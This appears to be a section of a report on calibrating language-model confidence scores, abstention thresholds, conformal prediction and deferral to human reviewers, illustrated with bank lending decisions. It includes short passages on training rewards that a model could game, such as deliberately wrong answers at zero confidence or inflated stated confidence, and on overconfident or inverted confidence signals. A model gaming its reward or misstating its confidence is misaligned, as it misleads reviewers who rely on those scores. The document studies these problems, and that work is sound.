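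Calibration is different from discrimination, which is how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones. Suppose the bank replaces every score with 0.78. Since 78% of the decisions are right, the new score is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero. But it is useless for choosing which files to check because every file has the same score, and its AUROC is 0.5. The original scores are less well calibrated but have an AUROC of about 0.71.

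The Brier score takes both into account. It is the average of $(p_i - y_i)^2$, where $p_i$ is the confidence in output $i$ and $y_i$ is 1 if the output was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower is better. The original scores get 0.156 and the constant 0.78 gets 0.172, so by this measure the bank should keep the original scores. If a vendor reports only a low ECE, the bank can't tell how well the scores separate right outputs from wrong ones.

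### Repairing a score

If the scores rank answers well but are too high, a simple adjustment can often fix them. The developer uses cases with known answers, held out from training, to learn a rule for converting old scores into new ones. The simplest rule, histogram binning, replaces each score with the accuracy observed in its band. In the example, 0.95 becomes 0.90 and 0.70 becomes 0.60.

Temperature scaling calibrates confidence scores using the formula described earlier for random sampling. The developer divides all the model's token scores by the number $T$ that makes the resulting probabilities best fit the known answers. With scores of 2, 1 and 0 for "decline", "approve" and "refer", the probability of "decline" is 0.67 at $T = 1$ and 0.51 at $T = 2$. "Decline" still has the highest probability, so the adjustment lowers the model's confidence without changing its answer or accuracy.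 Platt scaling, an older method for yes-or-no outputs, both rescales the score and shifts it by a constant.

These repairs became popular after *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) tested them on image and text classifiers. Temperature scaling cut the ECE of one 110-layer image network from 16.5% to 1.3%, while histogram binning cut it to 2.7%. More elaborate methods often did worse, because a rule with thousands of adjustable numbers fits the quirks of a small set of test cases.

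A calibration adjustment works only for cases like those used to develop it. *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers* (Desai and Durrett, 2020) found that temperature scaling worked well for early language models on familiar kinds of text. On unfamiliar text, it helped to train the model with targets slightly below full certainty. These adjustments do not correct wrong answers, and *DiCal* (2026), which proposes a newer method, warns that better calibration may lead people to trust outputs that are still incorrect.

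### How training changed calibration

Small neural networks in the early 2000s were usually well calibrated, but Guo and colleagues found that the larger and more accurate networks of 2017 were not. Once a large network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can still reduce its log loss by becoming more confident about them. That confidence carries over to new examples, where the network makes more mistakes.

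Language models at first seemed better calibrated. According to *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), Kadavath and colleagues found in 2022 that larger models were reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reported that GPT-4 was right on 93% of medical exam questions when it gave its chosen answers an average probability of 0.96. Its predecessor, GPT-3.5, was right only 55% of the time at a similar probability.

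The good calibration comes from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) argues that if a model put 70% of its probability on answers that were right only 60% of the time, it could lower its log loss by shifting some probability elsewhere, and training tends to find such easy improvements. The argument is partly proved and partly conjecture, but its predictions held up in experiments. Models that had only been pretrained were well calibrated when the researchers measured confidence by how often a model's sampled answers agreed in meaning.

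Later training on human preferences or on the correctness of answers does not use log loss, so it removes the pressure toward calibration. OpenAI's charts show that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and less well calibrated afterwards. Nakkiran and colleagues found the same pattern in other models. They also found that models were poorly calibrated when they reasoned before answering, because they could not predict at the start which answer they would reach.

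*The Alignment Paradox* measured the damage from later training in five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, comparing each with its pretrained version on 22,267 factual questions. After the later training, the models gave 10 to 35 times as many wrong answers with a confidence of at least 0.95. For Mistral-7B, about 4% of the answers above that level were wrong before the later training. Afterwards, in its chat format, 25% were wrong, and a bank that accepted every such answer would have had that error rate. Much of the increase came from the chat format, but in tests on three models without it, confident errors were still about 4 to 14 times as common as in the pretrained versions.

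### Why grading rewards guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, attribute confident errors to how developers train and test models. Their explanation starts with pretraining. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't work them out. The researchers show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a pretrained model that is well calibrated in a certain weak sense should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong.

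Most tests that developers use to compare models award one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 20% chance of guessing correctly gains 0.2 points on average by guessing and nothing by answering "I don't know". Of the ten popular benchmarks the researchers examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit. Developers who train models to do well on such tests are therefore training them to guess.

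Their remedy is to state a confidence target $t$ in each question and deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. If $p$ is the chance of being right, the expected score for answering is

$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only when $p$ is greater than $t$. With a target of 0.9, a wrong answer costs nine points. A model that is 80% sure would lose a point on average by answering, and one that is 95% sure would gain half a point. The researchers want this rule in the main benchmarks, because a separate honesty test would have little effect while the others still rewarded guessing.

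A bank can make the same mistake in its own tests. If it chooses between two models by the share of fields each fills in correctly, a model that invents entries for unreadable pages will beat one that leaves those fields blank.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) argues instead that hallucination is mathematically inevitable. One of its proofs lists all possible models and constructs a set of true answers that contradicts each model on at least one question. But in this proof, any output that differs from the true answer counts as a hallucination, including "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues point out that a program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database and declines all others would never hallucinate. Errors are unavoidable for a model that must always answer, which is a good reason to let models decline.

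### Rewards for honest confidence

Developers can also reward a model for stating its confidence accurately. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to give an answer and a confidence $q$, with the reward

$$R = y - (q - y)^2$$

where $y$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, claiming certainty earns 0.40 on average and stating 0.7 earns 0.49, which is the maximum. A rule under which the honest number always earns the most is called a proper scoring rule.

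The reward must also discourage the model from deliberately answering wrongly with zero confidence, since that confidence would be perfectly accurate. Under this rule, such an answer gets a reward of 0, while an honest answer with a chance $p$ of being right gets $p^2$ on average. With a logarithmic penalty instead of a squared one, an honest answer with a 50% chance of being right would average about −0.19, so the model would get a higher reward for a deliberately wrong answer.

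Only some penalties encourage calibration. If the penalty were the distance between $q$ and $y$, the model would do best by reporting 100% confidence whenever its answer was more than 50% likely to be correct. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) notes that some published training methods use rewards that are not proper scoring rules, and so don't necessarily encourage calibration.

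Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on questions that required combining several passages, some of which were missing. The table compares their method with ordinary training, which rewards only right answers, and with a second model trained to judge the first model's answers.

| Method | Accuracy, familiar questions | ECE, familiar questions | ECE, unfamiliar questions |
|---|---|---|---|
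| Ordinary training | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Ordinary training plus a second model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| Reward for honest confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |

The new reward almost removed the calibration error with little loss of accuracy, but only on the kind of question used in training. On six other question sets, the error was seven times as large, though still less than half the error under ordinary training.

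Later work has looked for weaknesses in the method and ways around them. According to *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a model learns only from the confidence values it tries, so one that nearly always states 90% or more will rarely learn that 50% would have earned a better reward. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) trains the confidence separately from the answer, so that improving one need not disturb the other. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) starts from penalties like those of Kalai and colleagues and averages them over many confidence targets, which can produce the same reward that Damani and colleagues use.

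### Measurements on recent models

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, on six sets of questions, following a plan registered in advance. On average, the models' stated confidence was 88% and their accuracy was 79%. They were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, as people tend to be.

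To vary the difficulty without changing the subject, the researchers asked models to guess a person's age at death from sex and current age, and to state the chance that the guess was within a given number of years. Official life tables supplied the true chances. For a margin of one year, the models stated a chance of 34% on average, when the true chance was under 10%. Over the whole test, the five models marketed as reasoning models had an average ECE of 0.04, and the other six had an average of 0.15. Reasoning therefore seems to help models state their confidence more accurately, even though it breaks the calibration that Nakkiran and colleagues measured by sampling.

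ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, gave 15 newer models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, including some that nobody could answer without having been at a particular place. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. One human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question scored 0.105. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, from the same generation as the Pro model, scored 0.367, so a bank can't assume that a vendor's cheaper model is as well calibrated as its best one.

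Five of the models scored worse than 0.1875, the result of guessing at random and always stating 25%. The Brier score also depends on accuracy, so this is weaker evidence of poor calibration than it seems. A model that was right 60% of the time and always stated 60% would be perfectly calibrated but score 0.24. Flash-Lite did have a calibration problem, since its stated confidence far exceeded its accuracy on two of the four kinds of question.

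The most difficult test used unsolved mathematics. In August 2026, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. They removed 13 that were already solved or badly stated. The model's average forecast for the remaining 87 was 62%, but it settled only nine (10%). Its forecasts still helped to pick out promising problems (AUROC 0.71). It settled 4 of the 17 problems it had rated at 75% or more, and 5 of the other 70.

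The selection probably made the overconfidence look worse, because a problem was more likely to get on the list if the model had overrated its chances. The model also made these forecasts before attempting the problems, whereas a bank needs a confidence score for an answer that already exists. The result is still useful to banks, because scores that are far too high can nevertheless put files in a sensible order for checking.

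### Unfamiliar cases and differences between groups

Confidence scores are least reliable on unusual cases, where they are most useful. The reward for honest confidence and the classifiers trained on activations both did worse on unfamiliar questions. According to *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026), entropy thresholds that separate good answers from bad in one field will not carry over directly to another. A bank that calibrated its scores on salaried borrowers would have to recheck them before using them for farmers or the self-employed.

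An average can also hide a group for which the score is badly wrong. Suppose 500 of the 600 invented decisions scored 0.95 concern salaried applicants, and 92% of them are right. The other 100 concern self-employed applicants, and 80% of them are right. Together they give the 90% in the table. The score is 3 points too high for salaried applicants and 15 points too high for self-employed applicants, so errors would pass unchecked at a higher rate for the self-employed.

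The recent measurements compare kinds of question, not groups of people, so they don't show how large such differences are in lending. The nearest evidence comes from *The Alignment Paradox*, in which confident errors were most common for subjects whose Wikipedia pages had between 10 and 10,000 views a month. By analogy, a model might make confident errors more often about applicants who work for small foreign employers than about those who work for famous companies. A bank should measure calibration separately for each group, using enough cases from each. With only 20 decisions scored 0.95, a perfectly calibrated model would get three or more wrong about 8% of the time.

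### Errors that every sample shares

Methods based on agreement assume that a model without the right answer will give several different wrong ones. When it gives the same wrong answer every time, semantic entropy is zero, just as it is when the model repeats a correct answer. *Semantic Energy* (2025) reports that in some datasets, nearly half of the answers that had the same meaning across samples were wrong.

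Most of the confident errors in *The Alignment Paradox* were of this kind. As a result, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.78 for the pretrained models but only 0.51 for the finished ones, which is almost the same as guessing. The method does not fail on all finished models, since Farquhar and colleagues had reached 0.79 with finished chat models. Their models were older and their questions different, and the later study concentrated on high-confidence errors. Farquhar and colleagues say that their method does not help with systematic errors.

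A hospital "safety gate" based on semantic entropy, which *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* describes as readily usable, would stop a model that gave a different dose each time but not one that had learned the wrong dose. Lowering the model's temperature makes this problem worse, since *HACK* (2025) found even more hallucinations that looked certain at a temperature of 0.5 than at 1.

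Comparing different models can help only if an error comes from the model and not from the file. In *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation* (2026), a single model often wrote programs that all failed in the same way, but other models mostly did not share its errors.

Entropy can also be misleadingly low when a model doesn't know the answer. If the model replies "I don't know" every time, its entropy is close to zero, so a program that uses only entropy will treat the refusal as a confident answer. The bank has to separate out refusals before it calculates the score.

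### What a reviewer can learn from a score

In the example with 1,000 decisions, 220 are wrong. A reviewer with time to check 400 files would find about 88 of the errors by picking files at random, but 160 by checking the 400 files scored 0.70. The other 60 errors would remain among the files scored 0.95. Choosing the score below which a person checks the file is a separate decision.

The reviewer also needs to know what the score refers to. If it refers to the number of accounts in arrears, the bank can look up the right answers and calibrate the score within days. If it refers to a prediction of default, the bank has to wait to see whether borrowers repay their loans. If it refers to a refusal, the bank usually never learns whether the applicant would have repaid. A score of 0.67 for "decline" may be only the probability that the model outputs that word. Unless the bank has compared such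 scores with outcomes, the reviewer shouldn't read it as a 67% chance that refusal is the right decision.

Even a well-calibrated score describes a group of cases. If 90% of decisions scored 0.9 are right, the score can't show whether a particular applicant's decision is among the 10% that are wrong. The score also doesn't explain the decision. The model could refuse one applicant because of arrears and another because of poor spelling, and score both decisions 0.9, but the bank could not write a lawful refusal notice from either score. If the arrears in the file belong to someone else, the model may still copy them correctly, which would justify a high score for the copying, but the applicant would lose the loan because of the wrong record.

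## Thresholds, abstention and referral to a person

A bank has to choose a threshold to act on confidence scores. The system acts on outputs that score above the threshold and abstains on the rest, which usually means referring them to a person. The right threshold depends on how much mistakes and reviews cost.

### Chow's rule

Suppose it costs a bank 50 dollars to have a loan officer review a file and 1,000 dollars to make a wrong decision, and that the officer never errs. If the model's decision is right with probability $p$, acting on it without review costs $1000(1-p)$ on average. That is less than 50 only if the chance of error is below 5%. In general, if a review costs $c$ and an error costs $L$, the system should act only when

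$$1-p < \frac{c}{L}$$

Here the threshold is 1 − 50/1,000, or 0.95. This calculation follows Chow's rule, published in 1970, which *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes as the usual starting point for later work on abstention. The version in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) lets the cost of review vary by case. If reviewing a complicated file took 200 dollars' worth of an officer's time, the threshold for that file would fall to 0.80.

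The cost of an error can also depend on its type. If a wrong approval costs the bank 5,000 dollars in unpaid debt and a wrong refusal costs it 500 in lost profit, the thresholds are 0.99 for approvals and 0.90 for refusals. The bank would then check its refusals less carefully than its approvals, because the applicant bears most of the harm from a wrong refusal. A supervisor who wanted the applicant's loss to count could require a higher threshold for refusals or have an officer review every one.

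Bad calibration can make the rule expensive to follow. If cases scored 0.95 are right only 85% of the time, acting on one costs 150 dollars on average, while an error-free review would cost 50. But as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out, the rule requires knowing only which side of the threshold the true probability is on. A score of 0.99 that should be 0.97 doesn't change the decision, so the bank should check calibration most carefully around 0.95.

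The average error rate can be low even when the error rate near the threshold is high. Suppose 1,000 decisions pass without review. Of these, 900 score about 0.99, and nine of them are wrong. The other 100 score about 0.95, and 15 of them are wrong. The overall error rate is only 2.4%, but reviewing the 100 lower-scoring files would cost $5,000 and prevent $15,000 of errors.

Real loan officers also make mistakes. If they get 3% of the referred files wrong, each review costs 80 dollars instead of 50, and the threshold falls to 0.92.

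The confidence targets that Kalai and colleagues propose for tests apply the same rule, with points in place of dollars. Developers are also trying to train models to follow such targets. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) presents a method for training a model to answer or abstain according to a target in the prompt. It notes that an earlier attempt failed to make models behave differently at different targets. A bank that used such a model would need to run it at several targets and count the errors at each.

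### Coverage and selective risk

Coverage is the share of cases on which the system acts, and selective risk is its error rate on those cases. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) writes them as

$$\phi = P(g(x)=1), \qquad R = E[\,\ell(f(x),y) \mid g(x)=1\,]$$

where $f(x)$ is the model's output for case $x$, $y$ is the right answer, and $g(x)$ is 1 if the system acts and 0 if it abstains. In the simplest case, the loss $\ell$ is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise.

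Raising the threshold lowers coverage, and it should also lower risk if higher scores go with more accurate answers. Cacioli (2026), in *Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals*, measured this trade-off for 20 models on 524 questions each. For every question, the model chose whether to keep or withdraw its answer and whether to bet on it, which gave four levels of confidence. The table shows the error rate among the most confident answers of three models.

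| Coverage | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 7.3% | 7.6% | 14.7% |
| 80% | 3.4% | 4.3% | 18.3% |
| 70% | 3.3% | 3.8% | 20.7% |
| 50% | 2.3% | 3.0% | 29.0% |
| 30% | 1.3% | 3.2% | 44.9% |

Most of the benefit comes from the first referrals. The fifth of answers in which Sonnet was least confident, about 105, contained roughly 24 of its 38 errors, so a reviewer would have found an error in nearly one answer in four. Lowering coverage from 80% to 30% would have meant reviewing another 262 answers to find about 12 more errors, a rate of just under 5%. With the costs used above, those extra reviews would have cost slightly more than they saved.

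The figures in the lower rows are less certain. Sonnet's 1.3% comes from two errors in 157 answers. Many answers also tie because there are only four confidence levels, so the figures may depend partly on how the ties were ordered.

DeepSeek-R1's scores were almost perfectly backwards. It was right on 25% of the answers it kept and 99% of those it withdrew. Reversing the scores would have made them excellent, but a bank that relied on them as given would have acted mostly on wrong answers and sent right ones for review. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept nearly everything, and was right equally often whether it kept an answer or withdrew it. Yet the preview version of the same model had one of the two best Brier scores in *ConfidenceBench*. A bank therefore has to test a model's confidence in the exact form it plans to use.

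### How thresholds perform on new cases

A threshold that kept errors below 5% on old cases may not do so on new ones. In *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models*, Rafe and Das (2026) tested this with Jev, the model in Priest's study that outputs probabilities instead of text. Jev sorted requests to a virtual assistant into 150 categories and, in a second task, made choices in invented business workflows, such as whether to pay an invoice. The table shows how many decisions the system could accept with a 5% limit on errors.

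| How the threshold was set | Requests accepted | Workflow decisions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| On the test cases themselves | 93% | 13% |
| On separate cases | 93% | 17% |
| On separate cases, with a statistical guarantee | 53% | 8% |

With the threshold from separate cases, the actual error rate was 4.9% for requests and 5.8% for workflow decisions, so only requests met the target. The guarantee in the last row is that the error rate will stay at or below 5% with at least 90% probability, provided the new cases resemble the old ones. Rafe and Das obtained it by trying 50 thresholds and using the lowest that passed a strict statistical test.

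The guarantee requires a stricter threshold than the 5% limit alone would, because an error rate just under 5% can't be proved from a limited number of cases. Even with no errors, a candidate threshold would need at least 122 accepted cases to pass the test. The threshold that passed for requests had an actual error rate of only 0.9%, so the system referred many requests that it would have handled correctly.

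The workflow figures depend partly on the answer key, which another model wrote. A fresh sample from that model matched its earlier answers only about 74% of the time, so some of Jev's errors may have been reasonable choices.

A threshold also gives limited protection against cases that don't belong in the system. With a threshold chosen on separate cases, Jev accepted 31% of the requests that fitted none of the 150 categories. Adding an "out of scope" option and choosing a new threshold cut this to 19.5%, while the system still handled 92.5% of the valid requests. "Unreadable" and "not stated" would be useful options in every field for the model that extracts facts from loan files.

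### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a method that outputs a set of possible answers instead of one, and guarantees how often the set will contain the right answer. To read the number of accounts in arrears from loan files with a 90% guarantee, a bank could proceed as follows:

1. It sets aside 999 files that played no part in training the model, and has people establish the right answer for each.
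2. It runs the model on each file and scores how badly the right answer fits the model's output. A simple score is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right answer.
3. It sorts the 999 scores and takes the 900th smallest as the cut-off.
4. For each new file, it scores every possible answer in the same way and outputs those at or below the cut-off.

If the 900th score is 0.80, the set contains every answer that the model gives a probability of at least 0.20. If the model gives "two" a probability of 0.97 for a clear file, the set contains only "two". If it gives "two" 0.55, "one" 0.35 and "three" 0.10 for a bad scan, the set contains "one" and "two", and the bank can refer the file to a person.

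In general, with $n$ calibration cases and an allowed miss rate of $\alpha$, the cut-off is the score with rank $(1-\alpha)(n+1)$, rounded up. *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality* (2026) gives the guarantee as

$$1-\alpha \;\le\; P(\text{the set contains the right answer}) \;\le\; 1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1}$$

which here means between 90% and 90.1%. The upper limit also requires that no scores tie.

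The proof comes from ranking the score of the new file's right answer with the other 999, from smallest to largest. If nothing distinguishes the new file from the old ones, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 900 smallest. This holds for any model, but a bad model produces large sets, which lead to more referrals.

The assumption that nothing distinguishes the new file, called exchangeability, means that every ordering of the 1,000 files is equally likely. A random sample of this month's files roughly satisfies it for other files from the same month. It fails if the bank starts lending to a different kind of customer or the vendor updates the model. It also fails for predictions of default if the bank calibrates on approved borrowers but applies the cut-off to all applicants. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective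 Prediction in LLMs* (2026) also sets thresholds on held-out cases, but does not claim a conformal guarantee when conditions change.

### What the average can hide

The 90% guarantee is an average over everyone. Coverage, in conformal prediction, means how often the set contains the right answer, and it could be 95% for nine-tenths of applicants and 45% for the rest:

$$0.9 \times 0.95 + 0.1 \times 0.45 = 0.90$$

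If that tenth were the self-employed, the sets would miss the right answer for more than half of them without breaking the guarantee.

The usual remedy is to calibrate each group separately, but the bank has to know in advance which groups to separate, and small groups make the result less reliable. The guaranteed 90% coverage is an average over all the calibration samples the bank might have drawn. With 999 calibration cases, the bank's actual coverage is usually within about two percentage points of 90%, but with 99 cases it can easily be six points off.

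Averaging over easy and hard files can also hide a high error rate among the decisions a bank acts on. A bank would probably act on sets with one answer and refer the rest. Suppose 600 of 1,000 sets contain one answer, and all 100 misses are among those 600. The guarantee still holds, but 17% of the decisions the bank acts on are wrong. To limit that error rate, the bank needs a guarantee on selective risk, like the one Rafe and Das tested.

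### Filtering a language model's claims

A model's summary of a loan file may contain 20 separate claims. If each claim is right 99% of the time and errors are independent, about 18% of summaries will contain at least one error. Referring every doubtful summary to a person would needlessly send many correct claims for review.

Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, proposed deleting the doubtful claims instead. A language model splits the answer into claims, and the system scores each one by how likely it is to be wrong and removes those above a cut-off. To set the cut-off, the developer uses answers whose claims have already been checked to find how strict the filter must be to remove every false claim from each answer. The conformal calculation then sets the cut-off at a level strict enough for 90% of answers. On average, at least 90% of new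 filtered answers will contain no false claims, again assuming exchangeability.

The guarantee covers only what remains after filtering, so a filter could meet any target by deleting everything. *Inference-Time Conformal Reasoning with Valid Factuality Control for Large Language Models* (2026) treats excessive deletion, or over-truncation, as a drawback to balance against errors.

Deleting even one claim can mislead the reader. Suppose a summary says that the file lists two accounts in arrears and that both belong to the applicant's former partner. If the second claim scores as more doubtful, the filter may remove it and keep the first. The loan officer then reads a true statement that makes the applicant look much worse than the full summary would.

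Reasoning poses a similar problem, because a conclusion may make no sense without an earlier step. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) requires the remaining claims to be coherent together as well as true. This helps when one claim is derived from another, but a filter might still drop a qualification like the one about the former partner, because it is not a step in an argument.

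A less drastic option is to make a doubtful claim vaguer. *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (2025) describes a method for doing this and reports a clear trade-off between accuracy and specificity on two sets of factual questions. For example, "two accounts in arrears" might become "at least one account in arrears". That may be enough for an officer reading a summary, but a scorecard that needs an exact number can't use it, so the file would still go to a person.

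All of these guarantees depend on how claims are judged to be true during calibration. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) allows another model to make that judgment by checking whether a reference text supports the claim. If the reference is the loan file, and the file contains someone else's arrears, a claim about those arrears counts as true.

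### Learning to defer

Chow's rule refers a case when the model is likely to be wrong, regardless of whether a person would do better. For example, a model might have an 80% chance of being right on each of two files. The first is so badly scanned that an officer would also be right only 80% of the time. The second is difficult because of an odd turn of phrase that an officer would understand 98% of the time, so only the second is worth referring.

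Learning to defer is a way of training a system to tell such cases apart. The system learns from cases where the developer has the model's output, a person's decision and the right answer. It then refers a case when the person is likelier to be right, or, if reviews are costly, when

$$P(\text{person right}) - P(\text{model right}) > \frac{c}{L}$$

If the person is always right, this is Chow's rule again.

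The benefit is easy to calculate afterwards. Rafe and Das prove that the accuracy of a two-stage system is

$$A = A_1 + e\,\Delta$$

where $A_1$ is the first stage's accuracy alone, $e$ is the share of cases it passes on, and $\Delta$ is how much more accurate the second stage is on those cases. If a bank refers 30% of its files and officers are 10 points more accurate on them, overall accuracy rises by three points. If officers are less accurate than the model on those files, referral makes the system worse, even if they are more accurate on average.

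The second stage can be another model. In one of Rafe and Das's tests, a small model passed 30% of requests to a much larger one, and the pair matched the larger model's accuracy of 94.2% at 37% of its cost. A bank could put a larger model between its small model and its loan officers, although the two models may make some of the same errors.

### CoDoC and later tests in medical imaging

CoDoC, from Google DeepMind and Google Research, was an early large test of this idea with real medical records. The paper was published in July 2023, after a 2022 preprint by Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*. CoDoC is an add-on to an existing diagnostic model and doesn't change that model. For each past case, it needs only the model's confidence score, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis (for example, from a biopsy), not the images.

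CoDoC uses these data to estimate how often the model and the clinician are right at each score, and refers cases to the clinician in the range of scores where the clinician does better. This range is usually the middle of the scale, where the score does not clearly indicate whether disease is present. CoDoC smooths the estimates across neighbouring scores because there may be few examples at any one score. Smoothing made little difference with large datasets, but did better than a simple threshold search when there were fewer than 1,000 training cases.

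The main test used mammograms from 25,856 women screened at two English centres between 2012 and 2015. Of these women, 414 had breast cancer confirmed within 39 months. In Britain, two readers interpret each mammogram, and a third opinion may settle disagreements. The table compares this double reading with the alternatives.

| | Cancers detected | Women without cancer cleared | Human readings per woman |
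|---|---|---|---|
| First reader alone | 62.7% | 92.8% | 1 |
| AI model alone | 64.9% | 93.9% | 0 |
| Two readers, with arbitration | 67.6% | 96.1% | 2.1 |
| CoDoC, referring to two readers with arbitration | 68.3% | 96.9% | 0.7 |

CoDoC detected about as many cancers as the standard system with a third of the readings. Dvijotham and colleagues report that it also reduced false alarms by 25%, although the figures in the table imply about 21%.

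The results for tuberculosis were mixed. The researchers added CoDoC to five commercial systems that read chest X-rays, using records of 23,954 people in Bangladesh. It reduced false alarms for three systems, even though all five were more accurate than the radiologists. It did not improve the two best systems. To see whether any referral rule based on the scores could have helped, the researchers let CoDoC choose up to ten ranges of scores and fitted it directly to the test cases. Even with this advantage, the gain was close to zero. A bank could run the same check on old files before hiring reviewers.

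All of this was a simulation on past records. Dvijotham and Cemgil (2023), in *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare*, call the work theoretical and say it did not take place in real clinics. The clinicians had read the images during their normal work, and might read differently if they received only the cases that were difficult for a machine.

A later test gave a less favourable result for ordinary learning to defer. *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) used 324 chest X-rays that radiologists had read both with and without AI help. The AI alone was right 92.0% of the time, radiologists alone 91.9%, and radiologists with AI help 92.3%. Ordinary learning to defer reached 92.0%, no better than the AI alone. The researchers suspect that the system had too little data to learn which cases to refer.

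They then added a third option, referring the case to the radiologist along with the AI's opinion. Accuracy rose to 97.5%, with 38.2% of cases referred. The system did equally well when it was given only the disease to look for and no information about the image. In effect, it had learned a short table of who should judge each disease. A similar table might be enough for a bank that found its officers were better at some fields and the model at others.

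The 97.5% figure may overstate what a hospital would get, because the researchers combined the opinions of several radiologists into one, and a single radiologist might be less accurate. Sun and colleagues also found improvements on two larger datasets, but they had to simulate the AI's performance and its effect on the radiologists.

*CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* reports a similar division of labour. Radiologists were better at diagnosing cirrhosis, and the model was better at diagnosing early liver fibrosis. Dividing the cases between them reduced the number that radiologists had to assess by 74% to 92%.

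Learning to defer needs a right answer for every training case, so a bank could use it for facts extracted from loan files but not for most refusals.

### Referral in official statistics

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics has used thresholds since 2014 when classifying workplace injuries. Employers describe each case in their own words, and the agency translates the description into six codes, including ones for the worker's occupation and the part of the body injured. According to the bureau's *Automated Coding of Injury and Illness Data*, a model assigns a code only if its confidence exceeds a set threshold, and people assign the rest.

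According to slides from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the agency chooses a threshold by testing several. For each, it combines the model's codes for cases above the threshold with human codes for cases below it, then compares the result with a set of carefully checked codes. It looks for the threshold that gives the best overall quality. Because human coders also make mistakes, the best threshold is not necessarily the strictest.

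In 2014, the model assigned only 26% of occupation codes and none of the other five kinds. For the 2021 and 2022 surveys, it assigned about 92% of all codes, leaving 8% for people. In 2023, the agency adopted a new classification that did not perfectly match the model's training data, and the share left for people rose to 19%. The increase was largest for the nature of the injury, from 5% to 28%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Percent of SOII codes automatically assigned by survey year*. The model's confidence fell when its task changed, so more cases rightly went to people.

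In 2020, COVID-19 produced many cases unlike anything in the training data, so the agency sent every case that mentioned "covid" or "corona" to human coders, whatever the model's confidence, and later added those cases to the training data. Similarly, a bank could have a person review every file that mentions a disputed account, because a model can be very confident in a decision based on arrears that belong to someone else.

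## Human review as a safeguard

Human review is the safeguard regulators name most often. Referring a doubtful loan file to a loan officer, for example, reduces errors only if the officer notices what is wrong with the decision. Many experiments have measured how well people do such reviews.

### Approving outputs and supervising a system

A loan officer who must approve each recommendation before it takes effect is "in the loop". This officer sees every decision but may have only a few minutes for each. An officer who watches a system act on its own, and steps in when something looks wrong, is "on the loop" and has to stay alert for a rare failure through hours of normal operation.

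In 2018 a self-driving car in the United States killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg. According to The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, the car had been driving itself for just under 20 minutes and alerted its operator 0.2 seconds before the collision. That was too little time to take control, so the operator could have prevented the crash only by watching the road the whole time.

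Supervisors can also miss faults even when they watch closely. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which 36 people oversaw an AI agent that wrote code. They were confident in its work but missed defects that caused no visible failure, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence of particular faults.

### What a reviewer needs

For an officer to catch a model's mistake, four things have to be in place:

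1. The officer has time to read the file itself as well as the model's recommendation.
2. The officer has information that doesn't come from the model, such as the original bank statements.
3. The officer can overrule the model, and doing so is not much harder than agreeing with it.
4. The mistake is one that a person could recognise from the information available.

Banks can easily undermine the third condition by accident. If an officer has to write a page to justify overruling the model but only clicks a button to agree, a busy officer will agree more often.

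The fourth depends on the task. An officer can check an extracted fact against the file, but not a prediction of default. If the credit report wrongly lists someone else's arrears, the officer may have to phone the applicant to find out. HIIG, a Berlin research institute that studied consumer lending, considers human judgement indispensable, particularly in ambiguous cases. In those cases it is also hardest to tell whether the model or the officer is wrong.

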